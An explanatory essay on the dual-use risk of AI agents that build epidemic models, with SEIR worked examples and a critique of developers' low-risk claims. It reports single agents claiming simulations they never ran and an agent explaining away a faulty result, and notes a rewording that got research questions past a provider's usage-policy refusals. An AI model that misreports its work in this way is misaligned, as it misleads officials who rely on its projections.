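# Dual-use risk in AI tools that build epidemic models: how the low-risk claim is made and how to judge it

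## Epidemic modelling, pathogen design and laboratory guidance: what each one is

An epidemic model is a mathematical or computer description of how a disease spreads through a population. Public-health agencies use these models to compare vaccination policies, estimate how many hospital beds an outbreak will fill, and project what may happen under different assumptions. Building one used to require knowledge of both epidemiology and programming. That has begun to change with modelling agents, which are AI systems that build, run and interpret epidemic models from instructions in ordinary language. Each agent runs on a backbone model, a general-purpose language model like those behind chatbots.

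Any work on epidemics raises the worry that it might interest someone who wants to cause one. Some developers of modelling agents respond in a sentence or two that they expect little danger of misuse because their tool does not design pathogens (disease-causing organisms) or help with laboratory work. To judge that response, a reader needs to know what the tool does, what pathogen design and laboratory guidance are, and what it means for a tool to add to someone's ability to do harm.

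### Dual use and uplift

A thing is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The glossary of the World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) applies the term to knowledge, methods, products or technologies that come out of peaceful research and that someone could use for harm. This definition is broad enough to cover most of chemistry and a good deal of statistics. WHO keeps a narrower term, dual-use research of concern, for peaceful research that a person could easily misapply to do harm "with no, or only minor, modification". It also distinguishes a hazard, which is anything with the potential to cause harm, from a risk, which takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

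So calling a tool "dual-use" establishes very little, and a developer who accepts the label has not conceded much. A developer's failure to apply it doesn't establish anything either. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) warns that many researchers may not fully recognise when their own work has dual-use potential.

It is more useful to ask how much uplift a tool gives, meaning the extra ability someone gains beyond what they could do with other available means. The equations later in this section have been in textbooks for decades, so a chatbot that recites them gives almost no uplift to anyone who can use a library. Running them on a realistic population is harder. *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani, 2026) points out that existing software libraries require programming expertise, while graphical interfaces remove that requirement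 but constrain what a user can simulate. An agent that takes instructions in plain language avoids both limits. This may be a large uplift for a health official who cannot program, but for an experienced modeller it mostly saves time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as one that compares people's performance on a task when using an AI system with a baseline such as internet access alone. Its glossary separately defines marginal risk as the amount by which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A tool that gives enormous uplift on a harmless task may add no risk, while even a small uplift on a dangerous task may matter a great deal.

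*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that AI safety researchers tend to discuss "uplift" in terms of whether the gain creates or amplifies risk, whereas people who study human performance use the word for any measurable improvement. The neutral sense is better for reading developers' claims because it leaves open whether a gain is good or bad.

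### Three kinds of help, by what goes in and what comes out

Epidemic modelling uses facts and assumptions about a population and a disease to produce curves of how an outbreak might develop over time. Gozzi and colleagues gave their agent a typical task, modelling a new respiratory virus spreading through Italy when nobody is immune. The model used the country's age structure and data on how often people of different ages meet at home, at work, at school and in the community. A few numbers described the disease: how many people each case infects, how long people carry the infection before passing it on, how long they stay infectious, what share of them need a hospital bed (0.8%) and for how long (10 days on average). The agent had to project hospital occupancy over 16 months under four strategies and compare each projection with a national capacity of 55,000 beds. The exercise represented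 the virus only by those few numbers, and the model has no inputs for a genome or proteins.

A biological AI tool works with the biological detail that an epidemic model leaves out. Its developers train it on data such as genetic sequences or protein structures, and it predicts biological properties or designs new biological entities. Much of this is ordinary medical research, and Bengio and colleagues count the design of components for treatments among the benefits. The worrying part is pathogen design, which means choosing or altering the biological make-up of a disease-causing organism. Researchers have already used a biological foundation model (a large model, trained on biological data, that users can adapt to many tasks) to generate a significantly modified virus, though Bengio and colleagues note that this virus infects bacteria, not people.

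A design is also only a file. AI-generated designs often fail to work as intended, so someone has to physically make and test them.

Laboratory guidance is help with planning, carrying out and troubleshooting physical lab work. A person asks about a procedure, perhaps with a photograph of a disappointing result, and a system, usually a general-purpose chatbot, replies with instructions. A good answer includes tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people ordinarily acquire only at the bench. In one test that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

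A model that does well on such a test may still not be able to make a beginner competent in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with minimal laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading language models of the day. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, a difference well within chance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI help multiplied success by about 1.4, but the plausible values ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is also consistent with no benefit.

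In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result for biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. Uplift evidently depends a great deal on the task. It also depends on when it is measured, since the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and their successors are much stronger. Neither figure can substitute for measuring how much a modelling agent improves someone's ability to model an epidemic.

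### The SEIR model

Most of the models in question are compartmental. A compartmental model sorts people into states and sets the rates at which they move from one state to the next. The standard example has four states, whose initials give it its name. Susceptible people can catch the disease. Exposed people have caught it but cannot yet pass it on. Infectious people can pass it on. Recovered people are immune. Datta, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling*, write the model as follows:

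dS/dt = −β × S × I / N

dE/dt = β × S × I / N − σ × E

dI/dt = σ × E − γ × I

dR/dt = γ × I

S, E, I and R are the numbers of people in each state at time t, measured in days, and N is the whole population, S + E + I + R. dS/dt is the rate at which S changes, in people per day, and likewise for the other three.

The Greek letters are rates. The transmission rate, β (beta), is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everybody that person met were susceptible. Because some people are not susceptible, the equations multiply β by S/N, the fraction of the population still susceptible, and then by I, the number of infectious people. The letter σ (sigma) is the rate at which exposed people become infectious. If that takes 3 days on average, σ is 1/3 per day. Similarly, the recovery rate, γ (gamma), is 1 divided by the average length of the infectious period.

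Suppose a town of 100,000 people has 80,000 susceptible and 1,000 infectious, with β at 0.5 and γ at 0.2. New infections run at 0.5 × 1,000 × 0.8, or 400 a day, and recoveries at 0.2 × 1,000, or 200 a day. Those 400 people leave S and enter E, so the same expression appears with a minus sign in the first equation and a plus sign in the second. The four right-hand sides sum to zero because the model moves people between states without adding or removing anyone. A computer repeats this calculation in small time steps, and plotting I day by day gives the epidemic curve.

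Working models follow the same logic but include more states, for people in hospital, the vaccinated and the dead, and an arrow from R back to S if immunity fades. Modellers also split each state by age or region.

### A worked example

The best-known number in the field is the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. The R in R0 is unrelated to the R in SEIR, which stands for recovered. In the SEIR model above, R0 equals β divided by γ.

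A disease might have an R0 of 2.5 and a mean infectious period of 5 days, the values Gozzi and colleagues gave their agent. If people stay infectious for 5 days on average, one fifth of them recover each day, so γ is 0.2. The transmission rate is then 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 per day. At that rate, each infected person infects an average of 2.5 people over 5 days, which matches the R0.

Now suppose that 60% of the population is immune before the disease arrives. Only 40% of the people a case would have infected can still catch the disease, and 40% of 2.5 is one, so each case produces one new case on average. With any more immunity, each case produces less than one new case on average and the outbreak dies away. Epidemiologists call this level of immunity the herd-immunity threshold. It equals 1 − 1/R0, and vaccination campaigns aim to exceed it.

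The 60% figure assumes a perfect vaccine. The vaccine in the Italian exercise reduced susceptibility by 85%, so by the simple calculation, about 71% of the population (0.6/0.85) would need to be vaccinated.

What if nobody does anything? It is tempting to answer that 60% of people catch the disease and then it stops. In fact about 89% do. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* contains a neat argument for the formula behind this number. Let x be the fraction of people who are eventually infected. Each of them passes on 2.5 infections on average, counting the ones that land on people who have already had the disease, so the average member of the population is on the receiving end of 2.5x. If these land at random, the chance of receiving none is e^(−2.5x), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. But the people who receive none are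 just the people who escape, and they make up 1 − x of the population. Hence:

1 − x = e^(−2.5x)

No rearrangement gives x directly, but putting a guess into the formula and repeating with each result works well. A first guess of x = 1 gives 0.918, the next results are 0.899 and 0.894, and the values settle at about 0.893.

The gap between 60% and 89% comes from infections that occur after the epidemic's peak. *The mathematics of multiple lockdowns* explains that the number of people carrying the infection is highest when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R0, here 40%. From then on each case infects fewer than one other person on average, but there are so many cases at the peak that they lead to many more infections as the epidemic declines.

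A planner can already use this result to estimate hospital demand. In a city of one million, 89% is roughly 893,000 infections. If 0.8% of those people need a hospital bed for 10 days each, the city faces about 7,100 admissions and 71,000 bed-days. Whether the beds run out depends on when those admissions occur, and the planner needs the full model to estimate that because the formula doesn't include timing.

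R0 counts infections per case but doesn't measure how fast they occur, so two diseases with the same R0 can spread at different speeds. If the infectious period is 10 days instead of 5, so that γ is 0.1, and the transmission rate is 0.25 instead of 0.5, R0 is 0.25/0.1, which is still 2.5. The herd-immunity threshold is still 60%, and 89% of people still catch the disease in the end. But the epidemic grows more slowly. With 3 days between catching the infection and being able to pass it on, cases of the 10-day disease double about every 7.3 days at the start, compared with about every 4.7 days for the 5-day disease.

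*Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) lists this among the common misreadings of the number, along with the beliefs that it measures severity and that it is a biological constant of the pathogen. The last of these matters most for understanding what a model contains. According to *Computing R0 of dynamic models by a definition-based method*, R0 reflects how long people are infectious, how often they meet others, and how likely each meeting is to transmit the disease. Ten meetings a day with a 5% chance of transmission give a β of 0.5, and so do five meetings a day with a 10% chance. A reader can't tell from β alone which combination produced it, or how much of it is due to the organism and how much to the people.

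The transmission rate also depends on the rest of the model. Gozzi and colleagues told their agent to calculate it from R0 and the Italian contact data rather than use a ready-made rate, because the contact data rescale it. The 0.5 above applies to a population in which everyone mixes evenly with everyone else.

### What the models are for

Much of the practical work is running one model several times with one thing changed. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, an American collaboration that began during the pandemic, gives many research groups the same set of assumptions and combines their projections to guide federal and state decisions. Datta and colleagues used one of its rounds to test their own system. That round had six scenarios, which paired each of three vaccination policies (no booster recommendation, boosters for high-risk groups, boosters for everybody eligible) with a low and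 a high assumption about how far the virus evades existing immunity. Nobody can know in advance which scenario will come true, so the projections are useful for their differences, which indicate how much a booster campaign would help.

Models for hospital planning need extra states, such as hospital and intensive care, but these do not affect how the disease spreads. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* shows that in a model with these two states, the rates that govern them affect only the clinical burden, not the total number infected. A planner can therefore revise the estimate of beds without changing the estimate of infections.

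Besides compartmental models, epidemic modellers use network models and agent-based models. In a network model, infection can pass only between people whom the modeller has linked as direct contacts, as *Mathematical models of SIR disease spread with combined non-sexual and sexual transmission* explains. An agent-based model simulates each person separately, with their own contacts and behaviour. These simulated people are the model's "agents" and are unrelated to AI agents.

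In February 2026, Datta and colleagues published EPIAGENT, an epidemic-modelling agent. Their paper ends with an impact statement, a short passage in which machine-learning researchers describe how their work might affect society. In it, Datta and colleagues write that they "do not anticipate significant ethical or societal risks" and that the framework "does not generate or design pathogens, or provide guidance for laboratory experimentation". The question is whether the absence of pathogen design and laboratory guidance is enough to make the risk of misuse insignificant.

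## Establishing what a modelling agent contains and can do

The EPIAGENT impact statement lists two things that the system does not do. Readers need to know what the system can do before they can check such a statement or decide how much weight to give it, so judging a modelling agent starts with an inventory. Six items cover most of it: the user's inputs, the outputs, the backbone model, the sources the agent can search, the code it can run, and the checks applied between a request and a result. Developers usually give this information in the methods section of their paper, many pages before the impact statement.

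Inputs and outputs show whether the tool handles any biology. The backbone model, the sources and the code show how far beyond epidemic modelling the same installation could go. The entry for checks needs care, because checking that an epidemic model is correct does not screen who wants it or why.

*Democratizing Infectious Disease Modeling* (Proctor and Chabot-Couture, July 2024) describes an early prototype assistant from the Institute for Disease Modeling, which is part of the Gates Foundation. A user typed a description of a disease model or uploaded a document that contained one. OpenAI's GPT-4 turned the description into a model file for the institute's existing simulator, which ran in a container (a sealed-off software environment), and another OpenAI tool plotted the results. The assistant could search only what the user uploaded, and the user was responsible for checking its work.

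When its instructions only described its role, GPT-4 got the file format wrong almost every time. Adding three example files to the instructions mostly fixed this. When the user asked for separate groups of younger and older people, GPT-4 wrote a file that ran without an error message but left out all transmission between the two groups. One follow-up message corrected the file, but someone had to notice the omission first, and the tool was meant to help people with little modelling experience.

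### From a description to a projection

Later systems, such as EPIAGENT, do far more of the modelling work. Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues introduced another, EpidemIQs, in a paper of the same name in October 2025. Gozzi and colleagues released the Epydemix Agent Framework, which was used in the Italian vaccination exercise, in September 2026.

EPIAGENT takes a scenario in ordinary language, along with weekly records of infections and deaths. A language model first draws a flow graph, which lists the states in the model and the permitted moves between them. For an SEIR model with deaths, the graph runs S → E → I → R, with another arrow from I to D. After the graph passes inspection, another language model writes the simulator code. The graph step is useful because a wrong arrow is much easier to find in a graph than in code.

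The new simulator has the right states but not yet the right rates. To find them, the computer runs the simulator repeatedly and adjusts the rates until the simulated curves match the recorded ones, a process that modellers call calibration. Datta and colleagues measure the mismatch as follows:

L = (1/P) × Σ [ MSE(x̂, x) + MSE(Δx̂, Δx) ]

Here x is the recorded series for one place and x̂ is the simulated series. MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between them. Δ is the change from one week to the next, and the sum runs over all P places. If the recorded totals are 100, 120 and 150 and the simulated totals are 100, 130 and 150, the only gap is 10, so the first MSE is 100/3, or about 33. The weekly changes are 20 and 30 in the record but 30 and 20 in the simulation, so the second MSE is 100. The formula therefore penalises a simulation that reaches the right final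 total through the wrong weekly changes.

Datta and colleagues ran the calibrated simulator on the six booster scenarios from the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, keeping the disease rates the same except where a scenario specified different ones. Wider vaccination gave fewer infections and greater immune escape gave more, as any epidemiologist would have predicted. These results are good evidence that the agent understood the scenarios well enough to build them, but not much evidence that the sizes of the differences are right.

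Given only a question, EpidemIQs produces a scientific article in five phases. In the discovery phase, agents search for relevant facts and work out any mathematics. In the modelling phase, they construct a contact network, choose the disease states and set the rates. They then simulate the epidemic many times, analyse the numbers and plots, and write the article. A user can approve each phase or let the system run unattended. One test question was whether a chain of transmission breaks because infectious people become fewer or because nobody susceptible is left. In the simulated network where people had broadly similar numbers of contacts, about 115 of 1,000 people were still susceptible when the outbreak ended, so it had not stopped for lack of people to infect.

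In the Epydemix framework, the AI normally does not write a simulator. Gozzi and colleagues built the framework on an existing software library and divided each study into four steps called discover, declare, run and inspect. The agent first looks up which models and parameters the library offers. It then declares the scenario in a short configuration file, and the framework checks every entry against a register of permitted values before computing anything. Tested library code runs the simulation. Finally, the agent requests summaries, such as the date of the peak, and writes up the findings.

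The Italian exercise shows how much judgement remains for the agent. Its first job was to turn an R0 of 2.5 into a transmission rate. Because the model has age groups, the agent had to divide the even-mixing rate of 0.5 per day by a number that summarises who meets whom, the spectral radius (largest eigenvalue) of the contact matrix. For Italy this is about 13.9, so the rate is 0.5/13.9, or 0.036. All four runs of the exercise with the framework got this right. One of them produced these results:

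| Strategy | Vaccination rate the agent chose | Peak hospital occupancy | Days above 55,000 beds | Share of people infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccination | None | 94,781 | 33 | 80.4% |
| Slow rollout | 0.1% a day | 81,309 | 29 | 72.7% |
| Rapid rollout | 1% a day | 3,183 | 0 | 5.6% |
| Moderate rollout with temporary cuts in school and work contacts | 0.5% a day | 15,299 | 0 | 26.3% |

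The 80.4% in the top row is lower than the 89% the simple formula gives for the same R0, because the formula assumes everyone mixes evenly, but mixing in Italy varies by age.

The second column matters most for anyone who plans to use the answer, because the prompt asked for "low", "moderate" and "high" vaccination rates without giving figures, and the agent supplied them. Its "high" rate of 1% a day means nearly 600,000 vaccinations on the first day in a country of 59.4 million. Another run used 0.5% a day for "high", which the run in the table used for "moderate". Across the four runs, peak occupancy under rapid rollout ranged from 1,090 to 45,161 beds. In every run, rapid rollout kept occupancy below the capacity line and slow rollout did not. But a health minister who read only the figure of 3,183 would not know that it depends on a vaccination rate the agent chose.

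### What the agent can search and run

EPIAGENT uses three OpenAI models: GPT-4o mini draws the graphs, GPT-4.1 plans and writes code, and GPT-4.1 mini does the checking. EpidemIQs uses GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, but can work with any model that can call tools and return structured output. Gozzi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and say that any comparable coding agent would work.

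An inventory therefore goes out of date when the agent's underlying model changes. GPT-4.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a user who replaces it with a newer one has a different tool under the same name. Datta and colleagues found that larger underlying models wrote sounder simulators with less guidance than smaller ones, although all of them did worse when the researchers removed the constraints.

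The systems differ much more in what they can search. EPIAGENT retrieves passages from a fixed collection of epidemiology textbooks and adds them to its instructions. When Datta and colleagues removed the textbooks, the agent fell back on the simplest models and often left out fading immunity or age-targeted vaccination. The textbooks also cut the average number of attempts needed to produce a valid graph by about 20%. EpidemIQs searches the open web through a commercial service and academic papers through Semantic Scholar, a literature index, so its search is not restricted to epidemiology textbooks. It reads only abstracts and summaries of key findings, which limits how deeply it can draw on any one paper.

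The Epydemix framework offers a register of parameters with default values from the literature, but it has no search engine of its own. The coding agent that operates it may well be able to search the web. In one set of tests, Gozzi and colleagues had to switch that ability off to keep the agent from consulting outside documentation. An ordinary user has no reason to switch it off, so two people with identical copies of the framework can have quite different tools, depending on their coding agents.

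The tools differ in what code they can run. EPIAGENT's language model fills in a fixed template and cannot alter the calibration procedure around it. EpidemIQs agents write and execute their own Python. In one run, when the supplied simulator could not handle contacts that change over time, an agent wrote another simulator. The Epydemix framework requires a coding agent that can read local files and issue commands to the computer. Its instruction file, which Gozzi and colleagues call the agent contract, directs the agent to use the validated route by default and to call the library directly when the configuration format cannot express a task. Those direct calls do not get the same validation. The contract is a written instruction and cannot stop the agent from running other code. For Epydemix, the accurate entry under "code it can run" is therefore whatever the user's computer allows the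 coding agent to run.

### What the checks catch and what they miss

EPIAGENT has the most elaborate checks of the three. Absolute rules for the flow graph forbid anyone from going from susceptible to recovered without being infected, or from leaving the dead state. A language model then reviews whether the graph fits the scenario, and every arrow must be justified. After calibration, the system checks that no state holds fewer than zero people, that the total population stays constant apart from deaths, and that cumulative deaths never fall. If calibration pushes a rate below zero, the system treats this as a sign that the model's structure is wrong and revises it, rather than just forcing the rate back up.

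To find out what the graph checks contribute, Datta and colleagues removed them. When a graph was then incorrect, the projection was also incorrect in over 87% of cases. This figure does not measure how often the agent draws a wrong graph, or how often unchecked projections are wrong overall.

The remaining cases, fewer than 13%, are arguably the worrying ones. Datta and colleagues call this outcome "incorrect graph, correct-looking result", and it arises because calibration can make a model with the wrong structure fit the data. Suppose that a real epidemic has a second wave because immunity fades, but the model has no arrow from recovered back to susceptible. If the calibration can vary the transmission rate over time, it may reproduce the second wave anyway, and a reader who sees the good fit has no reason to doubt the model. If the model is then used to estimate the effect of a booster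 campaign, the estimate will be based on immunity that never fades. In one example that Datta and colleagues print, the simulator fitted the data well while calculating deaths as a fraction of the people who recover.

The reviewing language model is also not very strict. In a sample review of a graph for the booster scenarios, it found that the graph had no hospital state, although the scenarios call for projections of hospital admissions, and no way for vaccinated people to become infected. It still passed the graph as valid, on the grounds that these omissions were acceptable simplifications or might be handled elsewhere in the process.

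EpidemIQs relies on agents reviewing one another's work and on comparing the numbers with the plots. Samaei and colleagues attribute about 60% of its failures to faulty logic or method and about 30% to convenient but wrong assumptions. In one failed run, the agent wrote its own simulator, which let the first infected people recover too early and made the outbreak too small. The analysis agent flagged the mismatch between the simulation and the theory but explained it as a real effect of changing contacts, and the error stayed in.

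One of the test questions suggests that such errors can get past human experts too. The problem is to find what share of a population to vaccinate when people have 3 contacts on average and each case infects 4 others. If people are chosen at random, the share is 1 − 1/4, or 75%, the familiar herd-immunity threshold. If only people with exactly 10 contacts are chosen, the standard calculation gives 10% of the population, but Samaei and colleagues report 11.25% among the system's successful results.

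Someone with k contacts can catch the disease from any of them and pass it to the other k − 1, so the number of people each case infects is the population average of k × (k − 1) divided by the mean number of contacts. Here the mean is 3 contacts and each case infects 4 people, so the average must be 12. To bring infections per case down to 1, vaccination has to reduce that average to 3. Each vaccinated person with 10 contacts removes 10 × 9, or 90, from the total, so vaccinating 10% of the population lowers the average by 9, which is just enough. The figure of 11.25% comes from forgetting that the disease can no longer spread through a link to a vaccinated person. The mistake is harmless here, since vaccinating slightly too many people still stops the outbreak, but it means that "success" in these tests is a looser standard than it sounds.

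The Epydemix framework's validation catches values outside the permitted range and settings that contradict each other, but it can't catch a permitted value that is a poor choice, such as an implausibly fast vaccination campaign. For some pitfalls, the only safeguard is a warning in the contract. For example, the framework's built-in measure of the share of people infected is wrong when a vaccine protects imperfectly, so the agent has to add up two flows of new infections instead. It did so in all four runs of the Italian exercise.

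Checks on the user's request are much less thorough than the checks described so far, which concern whether the model is right. In EpidemIQs, a component called SecretaryAgent starts the process only if it classifies the query as safe and within the system's scope. Samaei and colleagues evaluated EpidemIQs on five measures, but none tests how well this classifier works, and because the software is open-source, users can remove the classifier. Neither Datta and colleagues nor Gozzi and colleagues describe an equivalent.

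The company that supplies a backbone model may apply its own restrictions, which can block legitimate research. When Samaei and colleagues gave their five academic questions to a single agent running on OpenAI's o3, fewer than 30% of runs finished until they reworded the questions to avoid breaching OpenAI's usage policy.

### How well the tools work, and what they cost

Samaei and colleagues ran EpidemIQs 20 times on each of five questions. All 100 runs produced a complete report, taking just under 20 minutes and costing $1.57 on average. Writing the report was the longest phase. Human experts judged 79% of the runs successful, meaning that the conclusion was correct and the run's own simulations supported it. The success rate was about 90% on the two questions the researchers had used while designing the system and between 65% and 80% on the three new ones. It was lowest on the question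 about changing contacts, for which the system had no suitable simulator.

Reviewers also scored five of the hundred reports, chosen at random, and gave them an average of 7.98 out of 10. The reviewers were four doctoral students and one faculty member, who did not know where the reports came from. GPT-4o scored all the reports and gave an average of 9.04. It could see only the text, whereas the human reviewers could open the code and check whether the simulations had produced the results.

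The most informative experiment compares EpidemIQs with a single agent that had the same tools and equivalent instructions, and that worked through the task on its own:

| System | Runs completed | Task success | Human score out of 10 | Cost per study | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpidemIQs | 100% | 79% | 7.98 | $1.57 | 1,190 s |
| Single agent on GPT-4.1 | 78% | 22% | 5.06 | $0.91 | 214 s |
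| Single agent on o3 | 80% | 26% | 5.68 | $4.13 | 436 s |

The single agents sometimes reported simulations they had never run. On the vaccination question, neither ever reached the targeted threshold that the reviewers accepted.

A modelling agent can provide uplift beyond that of the chatbot inside it, even though anyone could ask the chatbot the same questions. GPT-4.1 succeeded 22% of the time working alone and 79% of the time as part of EpidemIQs, where two smaller models helped it. Most of the difference comes from how developers divide the work among agents and make them check each other. The gap may be smaller for newer backbone models, because a model that can do the whole job by itself has less to gain from this arrangement.

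Samaei and colleagues also estimate that a human expert would need 38.4 hours for the same work. They added up assumed times for each stage, such as eight hours for the mathematics and eight for the report, based on measured times for roughly similar tasks. They did not time anyone doing the work itself.

Gozzi and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether their framework saves effort for an agent that could use the underlying library anyway. They ran the Italian exercise four times with the framework and four times without it. The average cost was $2.98 with it and $4.89 without, and the average time was 582 seconds with it and 835 without. The framework saved time only in the planning stage, and carrying out the plan took slightly longer with it. Agents without the framework spent much of the planning stage reading the library's source code for information that the contract would have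 provided. Both sets of runs reached the same broad conclusions about vaccination.

They then ran 50 more sessions, in which the agent attempted each of five modelling tasks five times with the framework and five times without it. The framework did best on a task that involved fitting a model to data and projecting it forward, where it cut the median cost by almost half. On another task, a search for the best of 18 possible dates to begin a three-week school closure, it cost 1.81 times as much. The agent without the framework ran all 18 dates in one loop, while the framework stored each date as a separate study with its own settings, results and random seed. Gozzi and colleagues argue that the extra expense is justified because it makes every point reproducible. Their argument is reasonable, since only three of the five runs without the framework kept the full results for each date.

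These 50 sessions measured time, text and money but not whether the answers were correct, so the results can't be compared with the 79% for EpidemIQs to decide which tool is better. None of the three papers compares people who have the tool with people who don't, as an uplift study would. The papers therefore don't give a developer the evidence to claim that a modelling agent gives a beginner little or no new ability, or that it gives a great deal.

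### The completed inventory

| | EPIAGENT | EpidemIQs | Epydemix Agent Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A scenario in ordinary language; weekly infections and deaths | A research question | A study description; population and contact data from the library |
| Outputs | Flow graph, simulator code, fitted rates, projections | Contact network, simulations, plots, manuscript | Configuration files, simulation results, figures, written interpretation |
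| Backbone models in the tests | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Sources it can search | Epidemiology textbooks | The open web; abstracts and summaries of academic papers | The library's register and documentation; more if the coding agent has web access |
| Code it can run | A simulator written within a fixed template | Python that the agents write | Library commands, plus anything else the coding agent can run |
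| Checks on the model | Rules for the graph, review by language models, tests on the numbers | Agents review one another; comparison of numbers with plots | Validation of settings before each run; warnings in the contract |
| Checks on the request | None described | Classifier for safety and scope | None described |

The inventory supports the factual part of EPIAGENT's impact statement. Nothing in its column accepts a genetic sequence or produces a biological design, and its textbooks are about how diseases spread. The other two systems have much the same inputs and outputs, but they differ from EPIAGENT further down the table. When an agent can search the open web or run arbitrary code, what it can do depends on its backbone model and its user as much as on its developers, so the sentence from the EPIAGENT paper would be harder to defend for such a tool.

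Some other 2026 systems combine language models with epidemic models in ways that call for different inventory entries. In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026), each region has its own agent, which fits a transmission model to local data. The agents then exchange information and jointly decide how far to restrict travel between regions. Because their output is a policy, an inventory would have to record who can overrule it.

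*The Epi-LLM Framework* (Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to play the people in an epidemic simulation. The language models do not build anything, so the system is not a modelling agent. Once a day, each simulated person decides whether to go into quarantine, and the share who did so peaked at between 58% and 65%. Four different language models produced noticeably different epidemics, so the choice of language model is one of the simulation's assumptions, much like R0 or the length of the infectious period.

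## What developers say about the risk

EPIAGENT's impact statement is 57 words long. In it, Datta and colleagues present the work as machine learning in support of public health and write that they intend the framework "strictly as a decision support and modeling tool". They end by saying that they anticipate no significant ethical or societal risks and naming two things the framework does not do. They don't explicitly give these two points as the reason for their assessment, but they probably mean them as one.

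Written out as an argument, the statement looks like this:

1. Datta and colleagues intend EPIAGENT only for decision support and modelling.
2. EPIAGENT does not generate or design pathogens.
3. EPIAGENT does not provide guidance for laboratory experiments.
4. Therefore, EPIAGENT poses no significant ethical or societal risk.

There is no reason to doubt the first premise, and the system's inputs, outputs and sources support the other two. But the conclusion could still be false even if all three are true, so the argument needs another premise, most obviously that serious misuse requires one of the two abilities EPIAGENT lacks.

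That premise could mean that serious misuse requires someone to design a pathogen or do laboratory work, or that it requires the tool itself to provide the ability to do one of those things. The first reading is more plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because a person could get that ability elsewhere and still gain something from the tool. The argument therefore needs the second reading, which Datta and colleagues do not argue for.

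Even the stronger reading does not quite support the conclusion, which covers ethical and societal risks in general, because misuse is only one source of them. A health agency that relies on a wrong projection in good faith can do a great deal of harm. Datta and colleagues are well aware of this. They write in their introduction that such projections "directly inform resource allocation and clinical policy", and much of their paper is about stopping bad models from getting through. To reach their conclusion, they would also have to hold that their checks make the remaining errors insignificant. They hint at this in the impact statement with the phrase "enforcing epidemiological validity", but that phrase is strong given that the system's reviewer passed a graph with known omissions.

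The low-risk claim is also loosely worded. The word "anticipate" means the researchers are stating an expectation, which could be sincere but wrong. They also give no threshold for "significant", so two readers could agree on every fact about EPIAGENT and still disagree about whether the risk is significant.

Still, the statement has merit because Datta and colleagues make two specific claims about what the software does, and anyone who reads their methods section can check them.

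### EpidemIQs: the risks its developers name

Samaei and colleagues reach a different verdict about a fairly similar tool. In a subsection on ethics, they call the production of incorrect or low-quality papers the primary risk. Their example is the run in which a faulty simulator underestimated the size of the outbreak. An official who trusted such a result might lift public-health measures too early. The researchers also worry about the volume of papers, because a thousand manuscripts would cost less than $1,600 and human experts would have to find the time to check them.

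Samaei and colleagues write that automated modelling tools in epidemiology "possess inherent dual-use risks", and that a malicious user could in theory use the reasoning behind a vaccination study to cause harm. They consider the present version limited because it handles only standard epidemic models and has no access to health datasets. They think any future version with real mobility or health data should have strict access controls. They also object that the guardrails in commercial language models hinder legitimate work, and would prefer to give vetted researchers access to capable models for safety-critical research.

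The paper's conclusion lists more concerns and leaves them to future work. Someone could use the system to produce misleading forecasts or "scientifically plausible misinformation", on purpose or by accident. It might also make it easier to explore harmful scenarios or look for weaknesses in public-health defences. Connecting it to sensitive health data would put privacy at risk.

These concerns apply whether or not EpidemIQs designs a pathogen or guides laboratory work. Samaei and colleagues therefore reject the premise on which the EPIAGENT argument depends, although they do not discuss that argument.

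The two teams' statements differ partly because their tools differ. EpidemIQs writes manuscripts and EPIAGENT does not, so the worry about large numbers of papers applies only to EpidemIQs. The remark about inherent dual-use risk concerns automated epidemic modelling in general and would apply equally to EPIAGENT. The two statements may still be compatible, because a risk can be inherent and small, and Samaei and colleagues do not estimate how likely misuse is or how much damage it would do. One team thought the possibility worth mentioning and the other did not, but neither offers a measurement that would show which was right.

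Samaei and colleagues describe some safeguards, but only the query classifier is aimed at malicious requests. The software also puts a watermark on every report, and a usage policy forbids users to remove it or to submit the output to a scientific venue without significant human contribution and verification. These two measures address careless authorship and rely on the user's good faith, so a person who set out to deceive would ignore them.

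### The papers that do not discuss misuse

Gozzi and colleagues do not discuss misuse of the Epydemix framework in their paper or its supplement, and Proctor and Chabot-Couture do not discuss misuse of their 2024 assistant. Gozzi and colleagues note that they tested a single coding agent on a small set of tasks and that the field has no agreed benchmark. Proctor and Chabot-Couture note that they tried a small number of models, that the assistant would likely have trouble with large and complex ones, and that its plotting is imperfect. Both teams take errors seriously, and Gozzi and colleagues warn that an agent's mistakes "can have serious consequences" when the results inform real interventions. Neither team mentions that someone could use accurate results to cause harm.

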